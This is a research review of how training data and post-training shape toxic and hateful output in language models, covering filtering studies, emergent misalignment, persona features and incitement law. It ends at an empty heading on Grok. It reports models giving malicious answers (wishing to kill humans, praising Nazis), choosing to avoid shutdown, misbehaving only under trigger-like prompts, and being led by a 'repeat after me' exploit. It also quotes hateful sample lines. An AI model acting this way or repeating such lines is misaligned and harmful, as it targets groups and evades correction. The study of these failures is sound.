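Gehman and colleagues also gave two copies of GPT-2 further training on about 150,000 web documents, using non-toxic documents for one copy and toxic ones for the other. The toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 23% after the non-toxic training and rose to 77% after the toxic training. Blocking a list of obscene words in the original GPT-2's output lowered it only to 43%. The added text clearly caused the change, but both copies started from a model already trained on toxic pages, so the test cannot show what would happen if a model were trained without them from the start.

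In 2023, Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a different selection of training text. To test the effects of toxicity filtering, they used versions of C4 filtered at Perspective API thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. Heavier filtering produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising it, even after further training on the same labelled examples. A platform that wants a model to moderate comments would therefore do better with less filtering. Removing the least toxic documents instead produced the models that recognised toxicity best.

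Filtering out toxic text also affected question answering on topics unrelated to toxicity. Removing only text that scored above 0.95 for toxicity raised average accuracy by 0.2%. A threshold of 0.5 lowered it by 2.0%, and a threshold of 0.3, which left 61% of the C4 corpus, lowered it by 2.7%. Having less training data may explain part of the drop, as Longpre and colleagues warn, but not all of it, because a filter for writing quality left 46% of the data and raised accuracy by 0.7%. Toxic documents may contain useful material, such as novels and arguments, that is less common in the rest of the corpus.

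Quality filtering also made the models produce more toxic text. This is partly what one would expect, since the audits found a good deal of toxic writing in well-written documents. But removing the best-written documents also raised toxic output, which the audits' finding doesn't explain, and Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score can't account for these results.

The researchers also trained models with whole sources left out of the Pile. Without books, about 7% of the data, a combined measure of toxic output fell by 6.2%. Without Wikipedia, about 2% of the data, it rose by 4.2%, so harmless text seems to matter as well as toxic text. Both effects are small, and most of the fall from removing books came from one component, a test for biased completions, whose score went from 4.6 to 4.0 with a margin of error of about 0.7 on each score.

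### Adding text from 4chan

Longpre and colleagues measured how much toxic text a model produces before anyone trains or instructs it not to. Developers now nearly always take that step before releasing a model, so it is more useful to measure how toxic the model remains afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that some toxic text in pretraining could make the finished model less toxic, because developers can more easily suppress a concept that the model has learned well.

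Their argument depends on how models represent concepts. While a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Earlier research suggests that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, so activations that lie further in the "toxicity" direction go with more toxic text. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

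$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where *v* is an arrow of length 1 pointing in a concept's direction. Entanglement is 0 for a concept at right angles to all the others and 1 for a concept that lies along the same line as another. Three concepts spread as evenly as possible over a flat surface each have an entanglement of 0.5.

Steering means shifting a model's activations along a chosen direction while it writes. If the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical vocabulary, moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units away from the medical direction, and the model may start to write badly about medicine. With an overlap of 0.1, they would move only 1 unit. A developer can therefore suppress a concept more strongly without damaging others if its direction overlaps little with theirs.

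Li and colleagues tested whether more data on a concept helps a model separate it from others by training a tiny model that had to represent 12 patterns in 4 dimensions. When they supplied more examples of some rare patterns, the entanglement of those patterns fell towards the average of the others.

They then trained real language models using the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every model learned from the same amount of clean data, taken from C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse, in amounts that made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They trained each version twice from different random starting points. Keeping the amount of clean data constant meant that no model could do worse merely because toxic text had replaced something useful.

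The next experiment tested whether a simple classifier, called a probe, could tell toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements using only the model's activations. Probes did better on the model trained with 25% 4chan text than on the clean one. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but the 4chan model had more components in which a probe was very accurate. This matters because the steering method acts on only the 30 most promising components.

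The table gives the main results. Perspective API scores toxicity from 0 to 100. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, and a rise means that suppressing toxicity made the model worse at predicting that text. "Preference training" is direct preference optimisation, a post-training method that uses pairs of answers in which one is better.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
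|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

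Without any treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model on both tests, as expected if toxic training text simply makes models more toxic. After every treatment in the table, it was less toxic than the clean model. Preference training, the most relevant treatment for chatbots, gave it a large advantage with almost no increase in loss. Post-training on example answers alone gave it a much smaller advantage on ToxiGen (37.6 against 39.3).

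With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text in the training data increased to 10%, then began to rise again. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right share for their own models by experiment.

The steering results depend on the test. On ToxiGen, weak steering of the 4chan model beat strong steering of the clean model, at a much lower loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the clean model did about as well at a similar loss. Strong steering gave it a score of 13.3 at a loss of 2.88, while medium steering gave the 4chan model 14.3 at 2.85. One possible reason is that the probes were trained on ToxiGen statements, so steering with them may work best on similar text. Strong steering of the 4chan model reached the lowest scores in the table, but its perplexity on ordinary text nearly doubled, from about 14 to 25 (a loss of 3.23).

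The experiment also leaves some doubt about why the 4chan text helped. 4chan posts are toxic, but they are also short, informal and conversational, and adding them made the corpus larger. Li and colleagues did not train a comparison model with the same amount of polite forum chat, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from the toxicity. They also did not measure entanglement in the Olmo models, so better separation is a plausible explanation that they tested directly only in the tiny model. Perspective API can overlook politely worded hatred, so some of the low ToxiGen scores may reflect politer wording rather than less hateful content.

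I trust the direction of these effects more than their size. The models were small and trained on at most about 26 billion tokens, and their toxic text came from a single extreme source. It remains untested whether the same would hold for a model trained on trillions of tokens, with a little toxic text from thousands of sites.

### Rewriting unsafe text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) recommend addressing unsafe text before a model learns from it. In *Safety Pretraining*, they scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of them. They used a language model to rewrite moderately unsafe documents so that the text explained the harm. For example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a child asks a parent what the picture shows. They turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant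 declines a harmful request, and then into short moral lessons.

After pretraining and safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared when Maini and colleagues trained the models a little further on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety but can weaken earlier safety training. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

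| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest documents only | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten unsafe ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model never trained on unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it, and Li and colleagues argue something similar. The lowest rate, about 8%, came from a version also trained on unsafe text with a special warning token scattered through it. As this model generates text, a search procedure can discard the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the warning token. Adding the token only during later training gave a rate of about 30%.

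Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text, refusals and warnings at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models were trained only on safe text. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, and those that got the new material after 20% or 60% were the safest. With the search procedure that avoids the warning token, introducing the material at the start worked best. An early start also made it easier for a probe to separate safe from harmful text in the model's activations, especially when the text contained warnings. Models that started earlier also got more of the new material, but Sam and colleagues point out that more of it did not consistently make a model safer.

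These results and the 4chan experiment mostly measure different things, so they don't clearly contradict each other. Li and colleagues scored how rude or hateful a continuation sounds, while Maini and colleagues counted how often a model helps with harmful requests such as fraud or hacking. Polite instructions for a scam would score near 0 on Perspective API, and a model that insults a user has not complied with a harmful request. The two studies are most comparable where Li and colleagues attacked their models with prompts optimised to extract harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one. Without steering, the rates were 82% and 80%, so the 4chan text gave no protection by itself.

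The studies agree that removing unsafe text without replacing it can make a model harder to control, but they differ on what should replace it. Rewritten or labelled text seems a better choice than raw abuse for most developers, because a model trained on raw 4chan posts is more toxic whenever later safeguards fail. However, none of these studies directly compared a model trained on raw abuse with one trained on a rewritten version of the same posts, so this preference rests more on judgement than data. Labelling is also developing quickly. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the single warning with labels for 844 features of the coming text, and their 3-billion-parameter model was easier to steer than comparable open models.

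Filtering works much better when the aim is to remove knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and removed medical words and phrases from the training text. The largest filtered model would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, and the effect grew with model size. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one. Filtering may work less well on toxicity because a model needs far fewer specific facts to insult someone than to practise medicine.

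### What this establishes about toxicity, and why stereotypes are harder to test

The best-supported causal effect is that toxic training text makes a base model produce more toxic text. This effect appears in experiments that train existing models further, in those that train new models on filtered text, and in the 4chan experiment. Good evidence also shows that removing toxic text makes small models worse at recognising it. The claim that some toxic text makes a model easier to detoxify rests mainly on one study. In all of these experiments, the models still produced some toxic text after filtering, so a developer can't rely on the filter alone. Toxicity filters also tend to remove harmless writing by and about minorities, and the toxicity scores in these experiments don't measure that loss.

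Much less work of this kind exists on stereotypes. Nadkarni and colleagues say that direct experiments linking bias to training data are limited. One reason is the computing time they require. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) report that training BERT, a fairly simple model from 2018 that fills in missing words, takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor for a single run. They showed that a much smaller model, trained on 100 million words in about 30 hours, responds to several methods of reducing bias in much the same way as BERT.

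This model took less compute to train, so they could test changes to the corpus. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, such as "she is a surgeon" for "he is a surgeon". The resulting model preferred stereotyped sentences less often than one trained on the original text. The added sentences made the corpus 59% longer, so they also trained a model on a corpus lengthened with copies of random sentences. That model was only slightly less biased than the original, which suggests that balancing the genders caused most of the improvement.

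Nadkarni and colleagues made a narrower change. They took a partly trained model, swapped the gender of pronouns in the next batch of documents that mentioned certain professions, and repeated that stretch of training. They then tested whether the model was still better at matching "he" or "she" to a profession when the pairing fitted the stereotype. They conclude that the documents they could identify do not fully explain the bias. Some of it probably comes from documents in which no pronoun appears near a job title.

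A filter can remove a hateful post, but not a stereotype spread across thousands of ordinary documents, and cheaper computing won't change that. Swapping "he" and "she" in the training text works because English marks gender with a few words, but no similar swap exists for the way newspapers write about immigrants or disabled people.

Effects on decisions about people are even harder to test. A model's ranking of job applications is meaningful only if the model is fairly capable, and retraining capable models is expensive. Rathi and Radford, for instance, found that their models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for standard question tests to show whether filtering had worked. Tests of stereotyped sentences are less expensive but a poor substitute, because scores on them correlate only weakly with bias in actual tasks, as Trhlik and colleagues note. A corpus change that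 makes a small model less likely to prefer "he" for a surgeon is therefore weak evidence about whether a large model would shortlist a woman for the job.

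## How toxicity is stored in a model and why it can return after safety training

Post-training makes a model's output much less toxic, but it may not remove the toxicity the model learned in pretraining. If it did, later changes to the model would have nothing to bring back. Researchers investigate this by comparing a model's internal workings before and after safety training.

A model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which adds to the activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. Researchers find the direction that represents toxicity by training a probe on the activations for comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless. The trained probe is also a list of numbers, so it defines a direction. An accurate probe shows only that the activations contain information about toxicity. To test whether the model uses that information when generating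 text, researchers shift the activations along the direction and check whether the output changes.

### Preference training leaves the toxic neurons in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied this method to GPT-2 Medium, an early model with 24 layers. Their probe classified 94% of comments correctly. They then looked for parts of the model that push its activations in the probe's direction. Each layer of GPT-2 Medium contains 4,096 neurons. A neuron has a fixed "key" *k*, which determines when it is active, and a fixed "value" *v*, which it adds to the activations *x* in proportion to its activity *m*:

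$$m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 neurons whose values were most closely aligned with the toxic direction. One of them made words such as "garbage" and "trash" more likely, and another did the same for "delusional" and "arrogant". Subtracting one neuron's value from the activations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text.

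Preference training on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the score further, to 0.208, but hardly changed the keys and values of the toxic neurons. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the activations so that the toxic neurons were less active. For example, if *k* · *x* is 2 for one of these neurons before training, the neuron adds about 1.95 times its value. If the shift lowers *k* · *x* to −1, the same neuron adds only −0.16 times its value. When Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate, the score rose to 0.458, about where it had started. They concluded that preference training had bypassed the model's capacity for toxic text without removing it.

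Later research supports that conclusion but revises the account of how preference training reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models without preference training and set only their 256 most toxic neurons to the activity they would have had after it. If the improvement came from toxic neurons becoming less active, this change should have produced most of it.

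| Model | Toxicity before | Only toxic neurons changed | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the improvement in GPT-2 and between 2.5% and 17% in the newer models. The rest came from small changes in activity across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons pushed less in the toxic direction after training, while the others pushed more. Lee and colleagues' account, in which training bypasses a few toxic neurons, is therefore too simple. But training again barely changed the neurons' values, so Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that the model keeps what it learned.

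Because toxicity is so spread out, it may be harder to delete than a fact. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that a method resembling one for erasing hazardous knowledge worked poorly on toxicity. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues had more success by training models until a classifier could no longer distinguish their activations on toxic text from those on harmless text. The effect withstood later retraining better than that of ordinary preference training. They tested only two versions of GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter model, so it isn't clear whether the method would work on a large chatbot. Still, the result suggests that whether toxicity survives depends partly on how developers train against it.

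### The toxic persona

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a chatbot could start giving hateful and violent answers after training on examples that contained nothing hateful. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to write code with security flaws without warning the user, and it then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) mentions that some of these answers praised Nazis. In one exchange from the original study, a user offered the model a wish, and it replied that it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to generally bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

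At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. All of these copies became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on correct answers did not. For example, a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Their misalignment score is the percentage of answers to 44 test questions that show intent to harm or control people, or that promote illegal or unethical acts. It doesn't separate hateful answers from other malicious ones.

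A probe can find only a concept that researchers have chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues did not know which concept to look for, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each direction *d* is called a feature, and *f* is how active that feature is. "Sparse" means almost all the *f* values are zero. OpenAI's autoencoder had 2.1 million features, but only 64 could be active on any one token. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it most. The autoencoder learned from the base model's activations on pretraining text, so its features reflect what GPT-4o had learned before post-training.

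Wang and colleagues found the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after the bad-advice training, and steered the model with each one. Ten strongly affected misalignment, most of all one they named the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them behave better. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. The feature became more active even when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

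In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad examples. In the smaller Gemma 2 9B, training on bad examples made 17% to 28% of answers misaligned, and subtracting one feature reduced this to about 1%. Steering three of the models with randomly chosen features made at most 0.2% of answers misaligned on average, so the effect doesn't come simply from disturbing the activations.

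Features other than the toxic persona also drive misalignment. Several of the other nine that Wang and colleagues identified represent sarcasm. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used a different method in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimating how much each feature contributed to particular bad answers. The strongest feature they found, which they called "provocative", is most active on long, heated political arguments, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53%.

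### Pretraining text as a source of roles

To interpret the toxic persona feature, Wang and colleagues looked at passages from WebText, the corpus OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In one passage, two German airmen laugh about firing on a crowd in a market square. In others, a fan fiction character plans to trap a boy into marriage, and a man boasts of a system for seducing any woman he meets.

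A model plausibly learns such a feature because, once a story has shown that a character is cruel, keeping track of that cruelty helps predict the character's later lines. If a developer then trains the model on harmful advice, strengthening the feature improves the model's predictions on every example. The model may then also express other attitudes associated with cruel characters, such as contempt for women or admiration for dictators.

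Some of the passages condemn what they quote. The article with the airmen's conversation warns that the transcripts make disturbing reading, and another passage reports on a mock award for sexist remarks. The audit by Mendu and colleagues would probably classify pages like these as discussing harm, not promoting it. A pretraining filter that removed only hateful pages would leave these pages in, and the model could still learn from them how hateful people talk.

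A passage that activates a feature did not necessarily teach the model that feature. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the features in their four models. They found fictional villains, stories of domination and mocking opinion pieces, but didn't know whether the models had trained on those pages. A direct test would compare a model pretrained with such text to one pretrained without it, but they could not afford to pretrain both.

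Vetter and colleagues tested whether further training on this text would make a finished chatbot misaligned. When they turned the human-written pages into answers with as little rewriting as possible, no more than 4.6% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, and many were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers based on the same pages. Training on these raised the misalignment rate to 10.4% in Gemma 3, with few incoherent answers. Question-and-answer pairs based on random pages gave 4.0%, so both the subject of the pages and the form of the training examples contributed to the effect. Vetter and colleagues suggest that further training may attach a character the model already knows to its role as an assistant, which pages of ordinary prose would do poorly.

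Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Alignment Pretraining* that pretraining can supply a role. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their text about AI. Each test question described a situation and offered the model a good and a bad course of action, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered this rate to 9%. On questions without matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action on 34% of the first set of questions, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents.

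The text about AI therefore affected how the models behaved even after post-training. But the questions covered deception and the pursuit of power, not hatred, and nobody has run a comparable experiment with text about bigots. Documents about AI systems behaving badly raised the rate only from 45% to 51%, and after post-training, the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues note that this resembles Li and colleagues' finding that some toxic pretraining text can make a model easier to detoxify.

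### Hidden behaviour or a different default

These results suggest two accounts of post-training. It may suppress the toxic behaviour, which then returns when the suppression weakens. Alternatively, the model may have learned many roles in pretraining, and post-training makes the helpful assistant the one it usually plays.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes evidence that safety training often hides abilities the model still has, acting as a "wrapper" around them, and that later training on unrelated tasks can bring suppressed behaviour back. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that emergent misalignment works the same way. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming: the base model, the chat model, and a chat model further trained on insecure code. The base model and the insecure-code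 model gave similar probabilities to the answer about killing dangerous humans, while the chat model gave it a much lower probability. Giordani concludes that training on insecure code had eroded the earlier post-training.

The hiding account seems incomplete, because if it were the whole explanation, a chatbot without safety training should already be broadly malicious. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. It had a misalignment score of 7%, because of faults in a few areas, such as suggesting suicide to users who asked for help with a problem. It became broadly misaligned only after training on bad advice, to about the same degree as the safety-trained version did. Training it on harmless human-written text raised its score to as much as three times the original level, but mostly through the faults it already had. Further training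 can therefore bring out existing faults, as the hiding account predicts, but becoming generally malicious seems to require bad examples.

Experiments on the assistant role also support the view that harmful training changes a model's default behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports that training a model on bad advice makes one feature, associated with ChatGPT's usual explanatory tone, much less active. Restoring that feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the features that could restore good behaviour did not make the original model very malicious when suppressed. If malice were simply lying underneath the assistant role, weakening that role should have exposed it.

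Good behaviour also returns quickly. Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. So few examples probably reactivated a role the model already had rather than teaching it good conduct from scratch. On a wider set of tests, however, some bad behaviours remained above their original level after longer retraining.

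Dubiński and colleagues found that such a recovery can depend on the prompt. They retrained an insecure-code model on 10,000 harmless conversations, after which about 0.1% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the prompt resembled the earlier coding examples, the rate was 0.41%, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o. The difference was much larger in models trained on insecure code and harmless conversations together. When insecure code made up 90% of the training data, less than 0.4% of answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25% when the prompt resembled the code examples. In a related experiment, a GPT-4.1 model rejected fixed gender roles when asked an ordinary question about them, but answered "Women belong in the kitchen" when the same question came with wording like that of its training examples. A developer who tests a model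 in only one context may therefore miss hateful behavior that appears in another.

A single evil role does not fully explain how these models behave. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. Some versions gave harmful answers while describing themselves as well-behaved AI systems. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models give less stable answers when asked to play the same character repeatedly. The training may therefore damage a model's ability to maintain roles as well as change which one it takes.

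A change of default explains emergent misalignment in chatbots better than hiding does, but hiding explains the findings on toxic neurons at least as well. To help distinguish the two explanations, researchers could ask a misaligned chatbot and its base model the same questions in the same format, then compare how often and in what ways their answers are hateful. Similar answers would suggest that post-training had worn away, while more consistent malice from the chatbot would suggest a change of role. Giordani's comparison provides weaker evidence because it measured the probabilities of harmful answers supplied to the models, not the answers they generated. Researchers could also retrain safe chatbots on varied, harmless material that doesn't show an assistant at work. The hiding explanation predicts that the base model's toxicity would gradually return, while the change-of-default explanation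 predicts that it would return only if the new material favoured a hateful role.

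## Hateful output and incitement to violence

A chatbot that takes on a hateful role might insult its user, attack a whole religion, or urge someone to hurt that religion's followers. Weidinger and colleagues put all three in one risk category, but these outputs differ greatly in how the law treats them and in the harm they can do.

Offensive output is text that insults or upsets someone, for any reason. Hate speech attacks people because they belong to a group, though countries set different thresholds for it. Incitement urges or is likely to provoke hatred, discrimination or violence against a group. Violence itself is an act, and may be unrelated to anything the person read. For example, "you're an idiot" from a chatbot to its user is offensive output, while "refugees are parasites" is hate speech. A message asking an angry local group to meet outside a refugee hostel tonight and drive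 the residents out is incitement, even if nobody comes.

### A legal test for incitement

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement. Many national laws define incitement vaguely or not at all. In 2012, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) brought experts together in Morocco to agree on clearer criteria. The resulting Rabat Plan of Action appears in the *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). The plan is non-binding guidance. It draws on a definition of incitement as statements about a national, racial or religious group that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against its members.

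For criminal cases, the plan proposes a six-part test: the context, the speaker's standing, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, how far it spreads, and how likely it is to cause harm. A statement must meet all six to be a crime, according to Faith4Rights' *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022). The harm does not have to occur, but a court must find a reasonable probability that the speech would have led to action against the group. Speech that fails this test may still justify a civil suit, or may only be a matter for public concern.

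The treaty article covers only hatred based on nationality, race or religion, though national laws may also cover hatred of women, gay people or disabled people. In the United States, *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) allows the government to punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

Much of the test depends on things outside the text, as one real output shows. For *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation founded to fight antisemitism, tested six chatbots. When asked to write a script for a YouTube presenter, one model produced the line "Jewish-controlled central banks are the puppet masters behind every major economic collapse." The table compares that output with an imaginary case in which a well-known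 presenter reads the line aloud.

| Part of the test | The line in ADL's test | The line in an imaginary broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A study of chatbots | A week after attacks on local synagogues |
| Speaker | A program answering a researcher | A presenter whom the audience trusts |
| Intent | The researcher wants to expose antisemitism | The presenter wants viewers to turn on Jews |
| Content and form | A conspiracy theory with no call to act | The same |
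| Extent | A few evaluators | A million viewers |
| Likelihood of harm | Close to none | Possibly serious |

The line in the study clearly isn't incitement. The broadcast might be, although the presenter never asked anyone to do anything. A toxicity classifier receives only the sentence, so it would score both cases the same, and the score might be low because the sentence contains no rude words.

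Intent is the hardest part of the test to apply to a model. Under the plan, negligence and recklessness are not enough. Whether or not a model can intend anything, a court would probably look for intent in the user who asked for the text, the person who published it, or the company that runs the model. A company that carelessly released a chatbot that praised genocide could therefore fall outside this test for incitement, however many people read the output, though it might still be liable under other laws.

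### GPT-3 and "Two Muslims walked into a"

The best-known early evidence of a language model producing hostile text about a religious group comes from *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021). Abid, Farooqi and Zou prompted GPT-3 100 times with "Two Muslims walked into a". They counted a continuation as violent if it contained a word or phrase from a list that included "bomb", "shooting" and "behead", and 66 of the 100 did. When they replaced "Muslims" with "Christians", the rate was 13% to 15%. The violent continuations varied in weapon and setting, so the model was not just repeating a few memorised headlines.

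The model also completed the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to..." with "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time. When "Jewish" replaced "Muslim", it gave "money" 5% of the time.

GPT-3 probably portrayed Muslims as violent less than the reported 66% of the time. The keyword list included "ax" and "shot", and a match with part of a word was enough, so a story about a taxi would count as violent. So would one of the paper's sample outputs, from a later experiment, in which two men order "two shots of vodka". But accidental matches should be about as common for Christians, so they can't explain most of the gap.

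The keyword method also doesn't identify who commits the violence. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) reports that in 27% of violent completions from a later model, the characters named in the prompt were not the perpetrators. If the same rate applied to GPT-3, about 48 of the 66 violent completions would have Muslim perpetrators, still far more than for any other group.

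The association between Muslims and violence most likely comes from pretraining text. Abid and colleagues found it in the original GPT-3, which had not been through post-training, using a neutral prompt with no instructions. They attribute it to pretraining but did not examine the training data, so they can't say which documents produced it. The documents need not have been hateful, since a model could learn the same association from accurate news reports of attacks.

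The wording of the prompt still made a large difference. Adding "Muslims are hard-working" before the prompt made about 80% of the continuations non-violent. The violent share fell to an average of 46% across 50 positive adjectives, and to 20% with the six best. "Calm" had little effect, while "luxurious" worked well because it turned the stories towards money. A prompt in which the two Muslims walked into a mosque to worship peacefully still consistently produced violence.

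Post-training later reduced the effect. OpenAI retrained GPT-3 on human ratings to make InstructGPT, and the 2022 replication found violence in only about 3% of InstructGPT's continuations about Muslims, with none for Christians or Hindus. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, replaced the word "Muslim" with full names common among Muslims, and the rate of violence rose several-fold. This suggests that post-training had mainly changed how the model responded to the name of the religion. With the word "Muslim" in the prompt, the ChatGPT of the time showed a bias many times stronger than InstructGPT's, though still weaker than the original GPT-3's.

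A story in which two Muslims rob a bank demeans Muslims and may make readers more afraid of them, which is a representational harm. It isn't incitement, because it depicts violence by Muslims and doesn't call for violence against them.

### Tay and GPT-4chan

In other cases, someone supplied the hateful text after the model's first training. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter and adapted to what they wrote. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, including praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by users who exploited a weakness in the program. Tay copied some of the worst messages directly from users, who had found that it would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me".

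Tay was not a modern large language model. Microsoft said it had built Tay from filtered public data and material written by staff, including comedians. The main causes of Tay's hateful output were therefore its users and Microsoft's decision to let strangers shape what a public account posted. Filtering the original data more strictly would not have stopped Tay from repeating a new insult. Microsoft never published enough to show how much Tay had learned from users and how much it had only echoed.

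GPT-4chan was deliberately trained on hateful text. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, a forum full of racism and antisemitism. He then used bots to post about 15,000 of the model's messages on the same board in a day, without telling the people there. Many researchers condemned the experiment, and Hugging Face, which hosted the model, blocked downloads.

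The later training was clearly the main cause in this case. GPT-J had learned to write during pretraining, and it had no safety training to overcome. The experiment was much cruder than Li and colleagues' later work with 4chan text. The bots' output was hate speech by any ordinary definition, but its readers already saw many similar posts, so it is hard to know whether the bots made anyone more hostile than the board's human members would have.

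### Grok in July 2025

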